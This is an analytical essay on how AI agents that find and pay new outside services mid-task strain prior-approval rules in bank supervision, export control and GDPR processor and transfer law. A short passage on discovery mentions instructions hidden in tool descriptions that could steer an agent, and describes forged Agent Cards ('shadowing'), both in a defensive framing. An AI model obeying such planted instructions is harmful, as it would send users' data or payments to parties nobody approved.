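# Approval in advance and AI agents that find new counterparties during a task

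## What approval in advance is, and what agents change

Approval in advance is a rule that an organisation must identify and clear a counterparty before dealing with it. A counterparty is the outside person or organisation that receives data, money, goods or instructions. A bank follows such a rule when it investigates a payment processor before signing with it. An exporter follows one when it obtains a government licence before shipping sensitive equipment to a buyer abroad. Such rules appear in data protection law, AI regulation, bank supervision, corporate purchasing, export controls and sanctions. Most of them took shape when a person chose each counterparty and had days or months to do it.

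An AI agent is a system that plans steps towards a goal and carries them out by calling tools. Some agents can find and add an outside tool during a task, which makes it harder to approve counterparties in advance. The counterparty behind that tool may receive personal data or a payment within seconds, before anyone at the organisation has heard of it.

### Permission first

In *The Permit Power Revisited* (2016), the American law professors Biber and Ruhl define a government permit as discretionary permission, open to review by a court, to do something that a statute otherwise prohibits. They place permits on a spectrum from specific to general. For a specific permit, an applicant submits a file, the regulator investigates, and the activity stays "prohibited until permitted". A regulator issues a general permit for a whole category of activity, and anyone inside the category may go ahead,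 so the activity is "permitted until prohibited". Biber and Ruhl's short article in The Regulatory Review, *The Role of Permits in the Regulatory State* (2014), gives the Keystone XL oil pipeline as an extreme case of specific approval. Its example of general approval is the US Army Corps of Engineers' blanket permits, which let people fill in certain wetlands without filing any paperwork.

Biber and Ruhl recommend specific permits mainly where an activity is dangerous and its instances differ widely, and general permits mainly where the danger is low and the instances are similar. The number of permits needed also matters. The US Environmental Protection Agency once estimated that six million sources of greenhouse gases might need permits under the Clean Air Act, and it tried to postpone the requirement for the vast majority of them.

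Their subject is government permission. Many of the approvals that agents put under strain are private. A company clears its own suppliers, often because it will be held responsible, under a statute or by a supervisor, if it does not. In both settings, though, the default is that the dealing may not start until somebody with authority has approved it.

### Five steps that approval regimes share

Approval regimes differ in vocabulary and in severity, but most of them contain some version of these steps:

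1. Identify the party. The organisation establishes which legal person it is dealing with and, in stricter regimes, who owns it. Every later step depends on this one, since nobody can investigate or sue a company without knowing which company it is.
2. Assess it. The organisation, or a regulator, examines whether the party can do the work safely and lawfully. The purpose is prevention: an unsuitable party never receives the data or the goods.
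3. Bind it by contract or licence. A contract places duties on the counterparty and gives the organisation someone to hold liable when things go wrong. A licence works differently, because its conditions usually fall on the organisation that applied for it.
4. Record it. The organisation keeps a register, the signed papers and the reasons for its decision, so that a regulator or auditor can check later what it did.
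5. Monitor it. Companies change owners, move their servers and suffer breaches, so an approval that was sound in January may be unsound by June. Monitoring extends prevention over time and shows the organisation when to end the relationship.

US bank supervisors have published a detailed version of approval in advance. The *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships*, which the three federal bank regulators (the Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC) issued in June 2023, describes due diligence as work that a bank does before it selects a third party and enters into a relationship with it. That work may include checking who owns the third party and whether it or its owners are under US sanctions. The guidance also recommends keeping a complete inventory of third-party relationships. CSBS, the association of US state bank supervisors, lists the stages as planning, due diligence and selection,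 contract negotiation, ongoing monitoring and termination. Identification is part of due diligence, and record-keeping continues through every stage.

Under the regulators' guidance, a bank may have a third-party relationship without a contract or payment. Read literally, the guidance could therefore cover an agent's single unpaid call to an outside tool. Having a third party perform an activity does not reduce the bank's responsibility for it.

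A step in the approval process can serve one purpose without serving the others. If software automatically logs a call that has just sent a medical file to a stranger, the log is good evidence but did not prevent the disclosure. If the stranger accepted binding terms first, the organisation has someone to sue, but it may still have sent the file to a firm with poor security. Even the tedium of approval has some value, because burdensome paperwork can keep people from harmful activities that bring little benefit, according to the article in The Regulatory Review. That deterrent largely disappears when software can add a supplier with almost no effort.

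### What an agent does differently

The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, does not define an agent. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* reports broad agreement that an agent must be able to take in input from its environment and act in ways that may affect it, but calls the Commission's regulatory thinking on agents "only preliminary". *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) more specifically describes an agent as a system that breaks a goal into sub-tasks, calls external tools, carries out intermediate steps without asking permission for each, changes things outside itself (by sending emails or executing transactions, for example) and adjusts its plan in light of the results. It treats tool calling as the critical difference between an agent and a language model on its own.

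The operator is the organisation that runs the agent and answers for what it does. Regulators have given no sign that an agent's autonomy reduces this responsibility. The *Tech futures* report on agentic AI from the ICO, the UK data protection regulator, states that organisations remain responsible for the data protection compliance of the agents they develop, deploy or build into their systems.

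The agent calls a service, which can be an outside tool, another agent, or an API (an interface through which one program uses another). Every service has a counterparty, the company that runs it. Much of the difficulty arises because the agent deals with a network address and a description of what the service does, while the legal questions are about which company runs the service, where that company is, who owns it and what it has promised.

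In ordinary software, engineers close this gap before launch by connecting the system to services that people have already picked. Poulin's *Dynamic Integration for AI Agents* contrasts that practice with an agent that decides while running that it needs something more. Such an agent does not know in advance which counterpart it will need, or even whether a suitable one exists. Dynamic discovery means finding and adding a service in response to a need that arose during the task. Common standards such as the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which agents use to connect to tools and data sources, make the connection itself easier.

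In *Agentic Tool Sovereignty* (European Law Blog, 2025), Lloyd Jones imagines a recruitment agent in Paris that calls a psychometric test in the United States, a verification service in the United Kingdom, a skills platform in Singapore and a salary tool in Switzerland, all in under five seconds. Jones argues that EU law assumes that the parties settle supplier relationships before a system goes into use, whereas an agent can form them while it runs. States and companies therefore risk losing lawful control over the foreign tools that their AI systems use. Jones calls this control agentic tool sovereignty.

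Five seconds for four counterparties leaves little more than one second each. In that time, software can look up a name and write a log entry, but it cannot negotiate with a Singaporean company's lawyers or read a security audit and question the people who wrote it. The case is hard only if the operator had not cleared the four companies beforehand. If the operator had signed with all of them last year and approved these uses, it would just be using its suppliers quickly. Many commercial services also refuse calls from anyone without an account, which would stop the agent before any legal question arose.

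Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University gives a more everyday example in an article for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. A user asks an assistant to schedule a follow-up with a Dr Rossi. The agent uploads the doctor's last message to an outside summarising service to extract the proposed dates, and it uses a translation service hosted outside the European Economic Area for an Italian phrase. It also notices a mention of diabetes in an attached note and labels the mailbox "endocrinology". As a result, at least two outside companies that nobody had vetted receive correspondence from a doctor.

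Navaie draws a milder conclusion than Jones. He thinks the principles of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, still hold, so an operator should still use data only for a stated purpose and use no more of it than that purpose needs. He argues that the way organisations apply those principles fails, because it relies on stable data flows, predictable sets of tools and human approval at key points. He wants software to enforce the rules while the agent runs. His argument is persuasive for purpose and quantity, which software can test against the data in hand, but less so for the counterparty. His own remedies include allow lists for tools and transfer contracts that lawyers have checked beforehand, and both require someone to finish work before the call.

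The same limit affects companies that supply agents. Nannini and colleagues conclude that such a company's compliance depends on a full list of what the agent does in the outside world, which systems it connects to, where the data go and whom it affects. Nobody can complete the list of connected systems while the agent remains free to find new ones.

### An older problem in a new form

Long before AI agents existed, organisations were sending data to parties they had not chosen. A company that rents software from a cloud provider also relies on the provider's sub-contractors, and on their sub-contractors. Its staff may know these firms only as names on a web page. Online advertising goes further, because nobody at the publisher decides who sees a visitor's data. While a web page loads, software can send information about the visitor to many bidders for the advertising space and pick a winner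 in a fraction of a second.

Dynamic discovery can remove safeguards that both practices keep. In the cloud, people at a company selected each sub-contractor and signed with it, and the relationship usually lasts long enough for a customer to hear of a change and object. Advertising software chooses afresh every time, but only among bidders that have joined an exchange on the exchange's terms, and always for the same narrow purpose. With an agent, software, not a person, decides that the task needs another party, which one to use and what to send it. It decides again for the next task, with a different purpose and perhaps a different party.

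Agents that find new counterparties during a task are harder to oversee. *AI Agents Across the Atlantic*, a paper on EU and US law, argues that calling tools at runtime makes an agent's chain of actions less visible and gives attackers more targets. The ICO lists as a novel risk of agents the difficulty of working out who is responsible for personal data along the supply chain. Cloud customers have faced a similar difficulty, but their supply chains did not change from one task to the next.

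### Three kinds of rule

How much trouble an unknown counterparty causes depends on what the rule in question demands. Three kinds of rule cover most of the ground.

| Kind of rule | What it permits | Position of an unknown counterparty |
|---|---|---|
| Approved-party rule | Dealings with a named party that someone has cleared | Barred until someone clears it |
| Forbidden-party rule | Dealings with anyone who is not on an official list | Open, once the operator has established who it is |
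| Condition rule | Dealings in which the data, goods or country meet set conditions | Open, if the facts of the transaction fit |

Suppose the operator in Paris has never heard of the Swiss salary company. Under an approved-party rule, the call is unlawful however reputable the company is, because the required approval or contract does not exist. Faster checking does not help, because two parties must still agree to a contract and an authority must still decide whether to grant a licence, even if software can look up a contract in milliseconds.

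A forbidden-party rule allows any counterparty that is not on a list. The operator does not need the Swiss company's consent or a prior relationship with it. It needs only a reliable identity to compare with the list, and a computer can make the comparison almost instantly. Establishing that identity is the difficult part, because a service may show the agent a brand name that is not on the list when the company behind it belongs to someone who is. This is why the bank regulators include owners as well as the third party itself in their sanctions check.

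Condition rules depend least on who the counterparty is. The operator already holds the data, so it can know whether a file contains health information before the agent starts searching. It then needs a fact or two about the counterparty, such as the country where the service will store the file. These rules resemble general permits and share their drawbacks. By Biber and Ruhl's criteria, a general permit suits activities that are low-risk and similar to one another. The services an agent might find vary widely, so a prudent rule-maker would keep the permitted category narrow. Biber and Ruhl also warn that a general permit with no duty to notify leaves the regulator without information about who is carrying on the activity. Some conditions are also, in effect, approved-party rules. For example, where EU law allows personal data to be sent to a country on the basis of standard contractual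 clauses, which are terms adopted by the European Commission, the counterparty has to agree to those clauses.

A technical design from 2026 shows how the kinds of rule combine at the moment of a call. *Keep the Process, Change the Supplier* (2026) describes a gate that lets a request $q$ go to a supplier $s$ only if seven conditions all hold:

$$E(s,q) = \bigwedge_{j=1}^{7} e_j(s,q)$$

Each $e_j$ is a yes-or-no test, and the large wedge means "and". The tests cover whether the operator has approved the supplier, whether a contract is active, whether the service matches the expected version, whether the class of data is acceptable, where the data will be stored, whether the operator permits this type of action, and whether the service is working properly. The language model that proposes the call plays no part in authorising it.

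The gate can check all seven conditions at the moment of the call. Software can establish the data class, type of action and working order itself, and the location if the supplier reports it truthfully. But the gate cannot create an approval or a contract, which result from earlier decisions. The design therefore chooses only among suppliers that are already eligible, which makes it safer to swap one for another but provides no way to clear a new one. Because a supplier must meet every condition, the agent could not use the Swiss salary company even if it met the five conditions other than approval and a contract.

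## How an agent finds and uses a new service during a task

An agent that looks beyond the suppliers its operator has already cleared goes through a series of technical steps. *A Survey of AI Agent Discovery Mechanisms* (Jimenez, Feng and colleagues, 2026), written by a group of engineers at Ericsson, maps these steps and defines "agent discovery" as locating a suitable tool or agent and gathering the information needed to use it. The survey is an Internet-Draft, a working document of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. The draft dates from July 2026, expires in January 2027 and sets no standard.

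In the draft, an agent works in a loop of planning, acting and observing the result. Discovery is one of the actions available inside the loop, and it has five components:

- Lookup finds a candidate and returns a pointer to it, typically a name.
- The name is a stable identifier for the service, such as a domain name.
- The description covers what the service can do and how to call it.
- Trust covers the mechanisms for deciding whether to rely on the name and the description.
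- Interaction is the protocol through which the two sides then communicate.

Trust here means only that a cryptographic key can verify that a description comes from whoever controls a certain domain. This check does not establish that the person or company is competent, solvent or free of sanctions.

### From a missing tool to a payment

Suppose the recruitment agent in Paris has to propose a salary for a job in Basel, and nobody has given it a source of Swiss pay data. If its operator lets it search freely, the discovery might run like this:

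1. The agent finds its tools insufficient. The language model compares the task with the descriptions of the tools it has, and none fits. The operator knows nothing about a counterparty yet, and probably does not know that the agent needs one.
2. The agent queries a source, such as a company directory, a public registry or a search service. The operator knows who runs the source if its own staff set it up. The query can itself disclose information. Under the Agentic Resource Discovery specification (ARD), a proposed standard that Google, Microsoft and others announced in June 2026, the agent describes what it needs in ordinary language. A careless description could include the candidate's name.
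3. The agent receives candidates. Microsoft's *Introducing the Agentic Resource Discovery specification* explains that each result covers what the service does, who provides it, where it is and how to reach it. The operator may therefore have a company name at this point, but the name comes from a file that the service's own developer published.
4. The agent reads a description. The text goes into the language model's context, so instructions hidden in it could steer the agent before it has called anything. A guide from the Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that hosts several agent standards, advises developers to treat such descriptions as untrusted input. The operator knows only what the provider chose to write.
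5. The two sides authenticate. An encrypted web connection confirms that the agent has reached the domain it was looking for, but not which company runs it. The service may ask the agent for credentials in return. Many services do not: *Exposed by Design* (2026), a security assessment of MCP servers, cites a scan of 7,973 servers on the public internet, most of which lacked credentials under OAuth, a common standard for granting access.
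6. The agent sends data, perhaps a job title and a salary band, perhaps a whole CV. The operator can log exactly what left and which address received it. It cannot see what the counterparty does with the data afterwards.
7. The agent may pay. The operator learns the amount and the destination. With the newer payment methods, the destination is a string of characters on a blockchain and not a company's name.

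The operator knows even less than this, because the facts are in a log that employees might not read until much later. The worked example from Jimenez and colleagues also has seven steps, from resolving a domain name to sending the task. No one identifies a company or agrees to terms at any step.

### Where the agent looks

The risk in that sequence depends mostly on the second step. Jimenez and colleagues distinguish five settings by who controls which services an agent can find.

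| Setting | Who controls what the agent can find | What the operator can know before the task |
|---|---|---|
| Curated set | The provider of the agent application, which bundles the tools | Every service on the list |
| Local context | An administrator, for example on a company network | Every service on the network |
| Known partner | The partner, which publishes its agents under its own domain | The partner, but not which of its agents will answer |
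| Federated consortium | Several organisations that have agreed to trust one another | The members and their shared rules |
| Free-form search | Nobody, although a search engine or directory ranks the results | Only who runs the search |

Approval in advance can work in the first four settings. In the draft's example of a known partner, a travel company's agent looks for a hotel chain's booking agent. The travel company can sign a contract with the chain long before the two agents interact. In a consortium, the operator relies partly on the other members to vouch for their own services. Only free-form search lets the agent deal with a company that nobody connected with the operator has considered.

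In that last setting, a service that the agent has found may also refer to other services, and the agent can follow those references. The Swiss salary tool might point to a tax calculator, which might point to a currency service. Jimenez and colleagues note that the set of services the agent can reach then grows during the task.

The operator can observe this kind of growth, because its own agent makes each new call and software can stop or log it. But it cannot observe a salary service passing the data to a tax calculator. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which standardises how one agent delegates work to another, allows this. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, explains that the protocol treats the other agent as opaque. The client receives a description, a task number and progress updates, but no information about the other agent's tools, model or memory. That agent will often call outside tools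 to do the work.

### What the agent can learn about the company

A lawyer who had to approve the salary service would want to know at least which legal entity runs it, which country it processes data in, which sub-contractors it uses and what its terms are. The main discovery methods provide very little of this information.

With MCP, an agent usually starts from a server address or launch command that somebody has entered in its settings. Once connected, the agent's software and the server exchange information about which features they support. Jimenez and colleagues point out that the basic protocol offers no way to find servers and goes straight from local settings to interaction without a trust step. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP's Open-World Vision*, Nate Barbettini presents MCP as a protocol for parties with no prior relationship. He is describing a later stage, when an agent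 that already has a server's address can connect to it without having dealt with it before. Somebody or something must still supply the address.

The operator probably knows the company behind an address if an employee picked the company and typed the address in. The operator knows less if the address came from the MCP Registry, a central public catalogue. The registry checks that a publisher controls the GitHub account or web domain under which it lists a server. A start-up, a multinational and a fraudster with a new domain can all pass that check.

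A2A gives the agent more to read. The provider publishes an Agent Card, a small structured file at a fixed location on its web domain. According to specification.website's *A2A agent cards*, every card must include a name, a description, a version, the connection points, the capabilities, the accepted input and output formats, and a list of skills. The entry for the provider is optional, and in Ghumare's sample card it is an organisation's name and a web address, which may not be enough to identify a legal entity. Neither specification.website's list nor Google Cloud's list for an earlier version of the card includes the country of processing, sub-contractors or contract terms. An optional link to documentation might lead a human reader to these details.

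A card can also be false. The Agentic AI Foundation's guide describes an attack called shadowing, in which a forged card copies a trusted one except for the address that receives the work. Digital signatures are meant to counter such forgeries, but they are optional too. A signature links the card only to a cryptographic key, so somebody still has to establish which company the key belongs to.

Other proposals rely on the domain name system (DNS), which translates domain names into network addresses. One, called AID, would have a domain's owner add a line of text with the agent's address, the protocol it uses, a hint about authentication and, optionally, a public key. A rival proposal, DNS-AID, would reserve part of each domain's namespace for agents. In the problem statement that accompanies DNS-AID, *AI Agent Discovery (AID) Problem Statement* (2026), Mozley, Williams and colleagues seek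 discovery that does not depend on "manually defined configurations and relationships". Compliance departments do most of their checking when those relationships are set up.

DNS records reveal even less about a company than an Agent Card does, because they contain only names, addresses and keys. Most of these proposals are also useful only to an agent that already knows which domain to ask, so they make it easier to reach a known partner's agent but do little to help an agent find one it doesn't know.

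The engineers have deliberately left these legal questions aside. *DAWN Requirements* (King and Farrel, 2026), a companion Internet-Draft, expressly excludes trust in the services themselves and the policies for selecting them. Microsoft likewise writes that ARD does not replace an organisation's own decisions about trust. This division of labour is reasonable, provided that somebody settles these questions before the data leaves.

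Engineers could easily add the missing fields. The current *ARD Specification*, version 0.91 of August 2026, already lets publishers add terms from other vocabularies to their entries, which could include a company number or a place of processing. Someone would still have to check a provider's claims, such as a claim that it stores data in Zurich.

### Paying without an account

Opening an account used to serve as a checkpoint for commercial services. Someone at the operator entered the company's name and a payment card and accepted the terms, after asking the purchasing department in a larger organisation. The seller learned who its customer was, and the operator learned that it had a new supplier. Payment within the call can remove this step.

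The most widely deployed method is x402, named after the long-unused web status code 402, "Payment Required". *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. The agent requests a paid resource, and the server responds with code 402 and its payment terms. The agent's software signs an authorisation to transfer a stablecoin, a digital token whose value follows the dollar, and resends the request with the authorisation attached. An intermediary called a facilitator submits the transfer to a blockchain and pays the network fee. The server then delivers the resource. The agent doesn't need a username, and the seller sees only a wallet.

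Developers want such a method because card payments are too expensive for very small purchases. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) gives the payment company Stripe's standard US online rate as 2.9 per cent plus 30 cents. On a one-cent call, the fee would be about thirty times the price. Card payments also commonly take one to three business days to settle.

A buyer that pays through x402 gives up some protection. *Agentic Settlement Protocol* (2026) describes x402's three payment schemes. In the simplest, the buyer authorises the advertised price. In another, it authorises a maximum and the seller charges for actual use. In the third, the buyer deposits money once and signs a voucher for each request, and the seller later redeems many vouchers together. None of the schemes holds the money back until the seller delivers. A payment under the simplest scheme is also irreversible, so a refund depends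 on the seller sending the money back. Unlike a cardholder, who can complain to the bank, an agent's operator may have only the seller's wallet address.

*Sybil-Resistant Service Discovery for Agent Economies* (2025) calls the protocol permissionless, meaning anyone can set up a paid service without approval. An agent can therefore pay a service that went online that morning, run by someone no bank or marketplace has checked.

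The operator still has some control because it has to put money into the agent's wallet and can cap the amount. A ten-dollar cap limits the financial loss to ten dollars, but it does not limit which companies receive the money or how much a CV reveals. Opening an account also gave a person the chance to read the seller's terms. Whether an agent that pays also accepts them on its operator's behalf is a separate legal question.

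*Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (2026) lists Cloudflare, Stripe and Amazon's cloud business among the companies that have built x402 into their products. Google, Visa and Stripe also have their own agent payment protocols.

### How common open discovery is

Most deployed agents still choose from a fixed catalogue. The *ARD Specification* says that the prevailing model requires users or developers to install each service explicitly or write it into the code. Another draft at the IETF, from June 2026, reports that discovery relies on proprietary directories or manual configuration. Both documents come from developers of discovery standards who want to change this, and neither is a census of deployments, but existing products also suggest that fixed catalogues are the norm.

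*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 prominent agents at the end of 2025. Twenty supported MCP and six supported A2A. All six were products for businesses. An agent that supports MCP can connect to a new server when someone supplies the address, but it does not necessarily search for servers itself. Developers often promoted their own connectors over open MCP servers.

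Some large systems search for tools during a task, but only within a closed collection. InfoQ's *Uber Builds MCP Gateway to Govern Access to 800+ Servers* (2026) reports that Uber's agents can discover and call more than 5,000 tools, all connected to the company's internal services. An Uber agent may use a tool that its developers never had in mind, but it does not deal with a new counterparty. Similarly, Barbettini says that businesses that adopt MCP often have a list of servers that the IT department has approved in advance and a gateway that controls the connections.

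Product names can obscure the difference. Microsoft uses "dynamic tool discovery" for a Microsoft 365 Copilot feature that picks up new tools from a server the agent is already connected to, so the company running the server stays the same. GitHub's agent finder, one of the first products to use ARD, searches for whole services while the agent works. According to GitHub (2026), it searches only a registry the customer has chosen, shows only what the customer's organisation permits and installs nothing automatically.

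The supply of services is growing much faster than open discovery. The UK AI Security Institute's *How are AI Agents used?* counts 177,436 public MCP tools up to February 2026, against about 5,000 a year earlier. Downloads rose from 80,000 to 14 million. Tools that act on other systems, for example by running code or operating a browser, grew from 24 to 65 per cent of downloads in 16 months. The number of MCP servers that can make payments rose from 46 in January 2025 to over 1,200 a year later.

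A server usually offers several tools, so counts of servers are lower than counts of tools. Nordic APIs' *10 Interesting MCP Statistics* cites two directories that list over 21,000 and over 23,000 public servers. It also cites an estimate of 67 million downloads of local servers in April 2026. A download is weak evidence of open discovery, since it usually means a person or a script installed a known package. Local servers also run on the operator's own machine, and some send nothing to an outside company.

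Ling and colleagues used blockchain records to study x402 payments over 280 days to June 2026 on Base, the blockchain that carries the most x402 payments. They found almost 137 million payments worth about $44 million. Of these payments, 21 per cent were fictitious, because the money went from a wallet to itself or around a closed loop, and another 64 per cent stayed within clusters of linked wallets. Only $187,861, about $670 a day, demonstrably reached a service that the researchers could name. At most $20.3 million, about $72,000 a day, could have been genuine.

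The catalogue in which sellers advertise to agents was likewise much smaller than it first appeared. Its 25,163 listings on Base led to only 811 distinct payment addresses, of which 249 had ever earned at least $10. Of the 910 hosts behind the listings, 474 still answered with a request for payment. On this evidence, agents could buy from strangers in the middle of a task by mid-2026, but the market was tiny.

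Current figures for how often agents choose the right tool from a large catalogue are hard to find, and scores from older models would be a poor guide to how today's models perform. The known difficulties come partly from the catalogues themselves. *Hybrid Semantic Tool Discovery for Enterprise MCP Gateway* (2026) describes a company system in which an agent searches for a tool and then runs it. The search tends to miss tools with poor descriptions, however good the tools are. For public servers, *From Language to Action* (2026) reports substantial trial and error, because many are invalid, of low quality or incompatible. A failed trial inside a company wastes a call to an internal system, while each failed trial on the open internet may send data to another unknown party.

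Agents that operate a web browser can reach almost any website without consulting a catalogue of tools. Five of the 30 agents in Staufer and colleagues' index were browser agents. AISI found that general-purpose tools for open environments such as the web rose from 41 per cent of all downloads to half. If a browser agent pastes a CV into a form on an unfamiliar website, it has found a counterparty, just as it would have by searching a registry. An operator that controls only its agent's MCP connections would miss this.

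A fixed catalogue also doesn't guarantee that the customer approved the services in it. A customer that connects GitHub's agent finder to its own private registry can have its staff vet every entry first. If the customer uses GitHub's public catalogue instead, the agent can still find only listed services, but GitHub selected them, and the customer may never have heard of the companies that run them.

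## Personal data: processor contracts and transfers abroad

The GDPR regulates a call to an unfamiliar service in two ways. Article 28 applies when an organisation gives personal data to another company to process on its behalf, wherever that company is. Chapter V applies when personal data leave the European Economic Area (EEA), whatever the recipient does with them. A call that complies with one can still breach the other. For example, if the recruitment agent in Paris finds a translation firm in Lyon and sends it a CV when the operator has no contract with the firm, the operator breaches Article 28 even though no data go abroad.

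Both sets of rules cover only personal data, meaning information about an identified or identifiable person. They don't cover a question about what payroll clerks earn in Basel unless it includes personal data, such as an attached CV from a candidate.

### The contract with a processor

A controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on a controller's behalf. An employer that uses an AI agent to recruit is the controller of its candidates' data. A company that scores tests for the employer and does nothing else with the answers is its processor.

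Article 28 imposes three main requirements:

- The controller may use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees that they will comply with the GDPR.
- A written contract, which may be electronic, must bind the processor. It must describe the purpose and duration of the work, the data and the people concerned. It must also oblige the processor to act only on documented instructions, keep the data secure, submit to audits, and delete or return the data at the end.
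- A processor that wants to pass the work to another company, a sub-processor, needs the controller's written authorisation beforehand. The authorisation may be specific to one company or general. If it is general, the processor must tell the controller about each intended addition or replacement and give it an opportunity to object.

Agreeing the contract itself need not take long. A service can publish a standard processing agreement, and software can accept it almost instantly, provided the acceptance binds the operator under contract law. The operator can also prepare the description in advance.

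Judging a processor's guarantees takes longer. AEPD's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), guidance from the Spanish data protection authority, advises controllers to go beyond formal requirements where the impact on people warrants it, such as by running tests and studying incidents reported by other controllers. The GDPR makes the assessment somewhat easier by accepting a processor's adherence to an approved code of conduct or certification scheme as one element of proof. Software can check a certificate in milliseconds, but someone still has to decide whether it is enough for the data in question.

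The opportunity to object is the step that does not fit into a call lasting seconds. It matters when the operator is itself a processor, such as a recruitment agency working for several employers or a company that rents out agents. Each new service that receives client data from the operator's agent on those terms is a new sub-processor. The recruitment agency, for example, must tell the employers concerned and give them time to respond. The GDPR sets no number of days, but somebody has to be able to read the notice before the agent sends the data.

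The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, has made this step more demanding. Its Guidelines 07/2020 call for a list of intended sub-processors with each one's location, tasks and proof of safeguards. In Opinion 22/2024, the EDPB says controllers should also have the name, address and contact person of every processor and sub-processor readily available at all times.

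Navaie's article for the IAPP recommends that processors send such notices whenever a change happens, instead of in quarterly emails. This would give clients more current information, but a notice sent as the agent calls a new service still leaves no time to object. The agent could instead wait to use the service until a later task, after the objection period has passed. A client could also state its objections in advance, for example by ruling out any sub-processor outside the EEA. That would block some bad choices, but the client would still have no chance to object to a particular company that met its conditions.

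An employer that runs its own agent is the controller, so it doesn't have to give anyone time to object before it engages a processor directly. It can use the processor as soon as it has assessed the service and agreed a contract. If the processor uses sub-processors, the employer has to authorise those too.

### Whether the service is a processor

Not every company behind a service is a processor. To work out its role, AEPD starts by asking what the relationship would be if the operator carried out the same task without an agent. The operator then considers any extra processing that the agent's components cause. This produces different answers for different calls:

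| What the agent does | Role of the company behind the service |
|---|---|
| Looks up non-personal information, such as opening hours, without revealing who is asking | None under data protection law |
| Sends non-personal text for translation or storage, with no link to a user | None under data protection law |
| Sends similar text to a service that links it to a user, for example to remember earlier exchanges | Processor |
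| Sends personal data for the service to work on as part of the operator's task | Processor |
| Obtains personal data from another organisation's records | Separate controller |
| Gives personal data to a company for that company's own dealings | Depends on the relationship; an insurer that receives treatment details from a clinic is a separate controller |

If the operator rents the whole agent from another company, that company is also a processor for the personal data it handles in the operator's task.

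Jones argues that the distinction between controller and processor collapses when agents choose their own tools. This is a real difficulty because the legal definitions depend on who determines the purposes and means of the processing, and some of the means are picked during the task by software, which is not a legal person. The University of Exeter's *Agentic AI tests the limits of data protection law, study finds* summarises a study by Ana Beduschi, who argues that agents are tools deployed by people or organisations and should not count as controllers. In her view, the operator is responsible for the agent's choice of service, as it would be for an employee's.

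AEPD and Beduschi have the stronger legal argument, but the table requires a fact that the operator may not have. A psychometric testing company that only scores answers is a processor. If it also keeps the answers to improve its own tests, it becomes a controller for that second use. The agent would send the same data in both cases, and the difference may be in terms that nobody at the operator has read.

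The operator has to prepare differently for each role. A processor needs an Article 28 contract. Disclosure to another controller needs its own legal basis, such as a legitimate interest that outweighs the candidate's interests, and the candidate must be told about the disclosure. An operator that misjudges the role may therefore lack the contract or legal basis it needs.

AEPD acknowledges that outside services may reuse personal data, for example to retrain language models. A service may also ask for consent to further uses through its own interface, and AEPD warns against letting an agent give that consent automatically without some control. It tells controllers to document the data flows and identify each third party's role. In its earlier *Generative AI fifth call for evidence*, the UK's ICO likewise asks organisations in an AI supply chain to examine how much control each one has and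 to document the result.

Nannini and colleagues propose checking whether each tool in an agent's catalogue processes personal data. When a company's role varies between requests, the IAPP article suggests putting a rule that determines the role for each request in both the contract and the software. Both methods work well for a fixed set of services, but neither helps with a service that has no catalogue entry and no contract.

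AI could shorten some of this work. The AEPD sees an opportunity for agents to monitor the contracts and changing terms of many suppliers. A language model could read a processing agreement in seconds and flag a clause that allows training on customer data, but the agreement would not show whether the supplier complies with it.

### Transfers to countries with an adequacy decision

A transfer takes place when a controller or processor subject to the GDPR sends personal data, or makes it available, to another controller or processor outside the EEA. Chapter V allows this on three main grounds, which an exporter considers in order: an adequacy decision, appropriate safeguards, and a short list of exceptions. The maximum fine for an unlawful transfer is €20 million or 4 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum for a breach of Article 28 is half that.

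An adequacy decision is a finding by the European Commission that a country protects personal data to a standard essentially equivalent to the EU's. While the decision is in force, data may go to that country without a special contract or permit. Of the three grounds, this one suits agents best because the Commission has already assessed the country, so the operator can approve the transfer without knowing much about the company.

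Software can check a country against a list almost instantly, but it needs the right country as input. The basic descriptions that services publish for agents often omit where they process data. A server's location can also mislead, because giving staff in another country remote access to the data may amount to a transfer there. In May 2025 Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) fined TikTok €530 million in a case about remote access from China to European users' data. TikTok challenged the decision in court.

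*From Rights to Runtime*, a paper on privacy engineering, describes a control in the agent's software that tests purpose, necessity and region on every tool call and records the decision. This control can enforce an adequacy rule well if the region data is reliable, but it cannot supply the agreement that transfers to other destinations require.

### The standard clauses, part by part

Without an adequacy decision, the company sending the data (the exporter) normally needs one of the appropriate safeguards in Article 46. Large groups can use binding corporate rules for transfers between their own companies, but these rules don't cover transfers to companies outside the group. Exporters usually use the standard contractual clauses (SCCs) with the company receiving the data (the importer). The Commission adopted the current SCCs in June 2021.

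The standard contractual clauses (SCCs) come in four modules for different combinations of controllers and processors. The parties may not change the protective text, but they choose the right module and fill in the details. An operator cannot choose the right module without knowing whether the service is a controller or a processor. The modules for transfers to processors also satisfy Article 28, so one document can cover both the transfer and the processor contract.

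Several parts depend on knowing the importer:

- Annex I.A names the parties. It asks for their addresses, contact persons, roles, signatures and dates. The operator can complete only its own half before it knows who the importer is.
- Clause 6 and Annex I.B describe the transfer: whose data, what data, how often, for what purpose and for how long. An operator can prepare most of this for a recurring task, although the retention period depends partly on the service.
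- Annex II sets out the importer's security measures, in specific terms. The operator can set minimum standards in advance, but only the importer can describe what it actually does.
- Clause 8 limits onward transfers to third parties outside the EU. The importer may pass the data on if, for example, the third party agrees to be bound by the SCCs or is in a country with an adequacy decision that covers the transfer. A processor also needs the exporter's documented instructions.
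- Clause 9 requires authorisation of a processor's sub-processors. The parties choose between specific and general authorisation and fill in a notice period. The operator can choose the period beforehand but cannot review the list of sub-processors until it has one.
- Clause 14 requires an assessment of the law and practice in the destination country, in light of the particular transfer.

The rules on onward transfers and sub-processors also apply to a foreign service that uses agents. If a skills platform in Singapore signs the SCCs as a processor and its agent then finds a data-cleaning company in a third country, the platform needs authority to use that company and must put the required safeguards in place. The employer in Paris may never see the platform's call to that company, because protocols such as A2A hide the tools the platform's agent uses.

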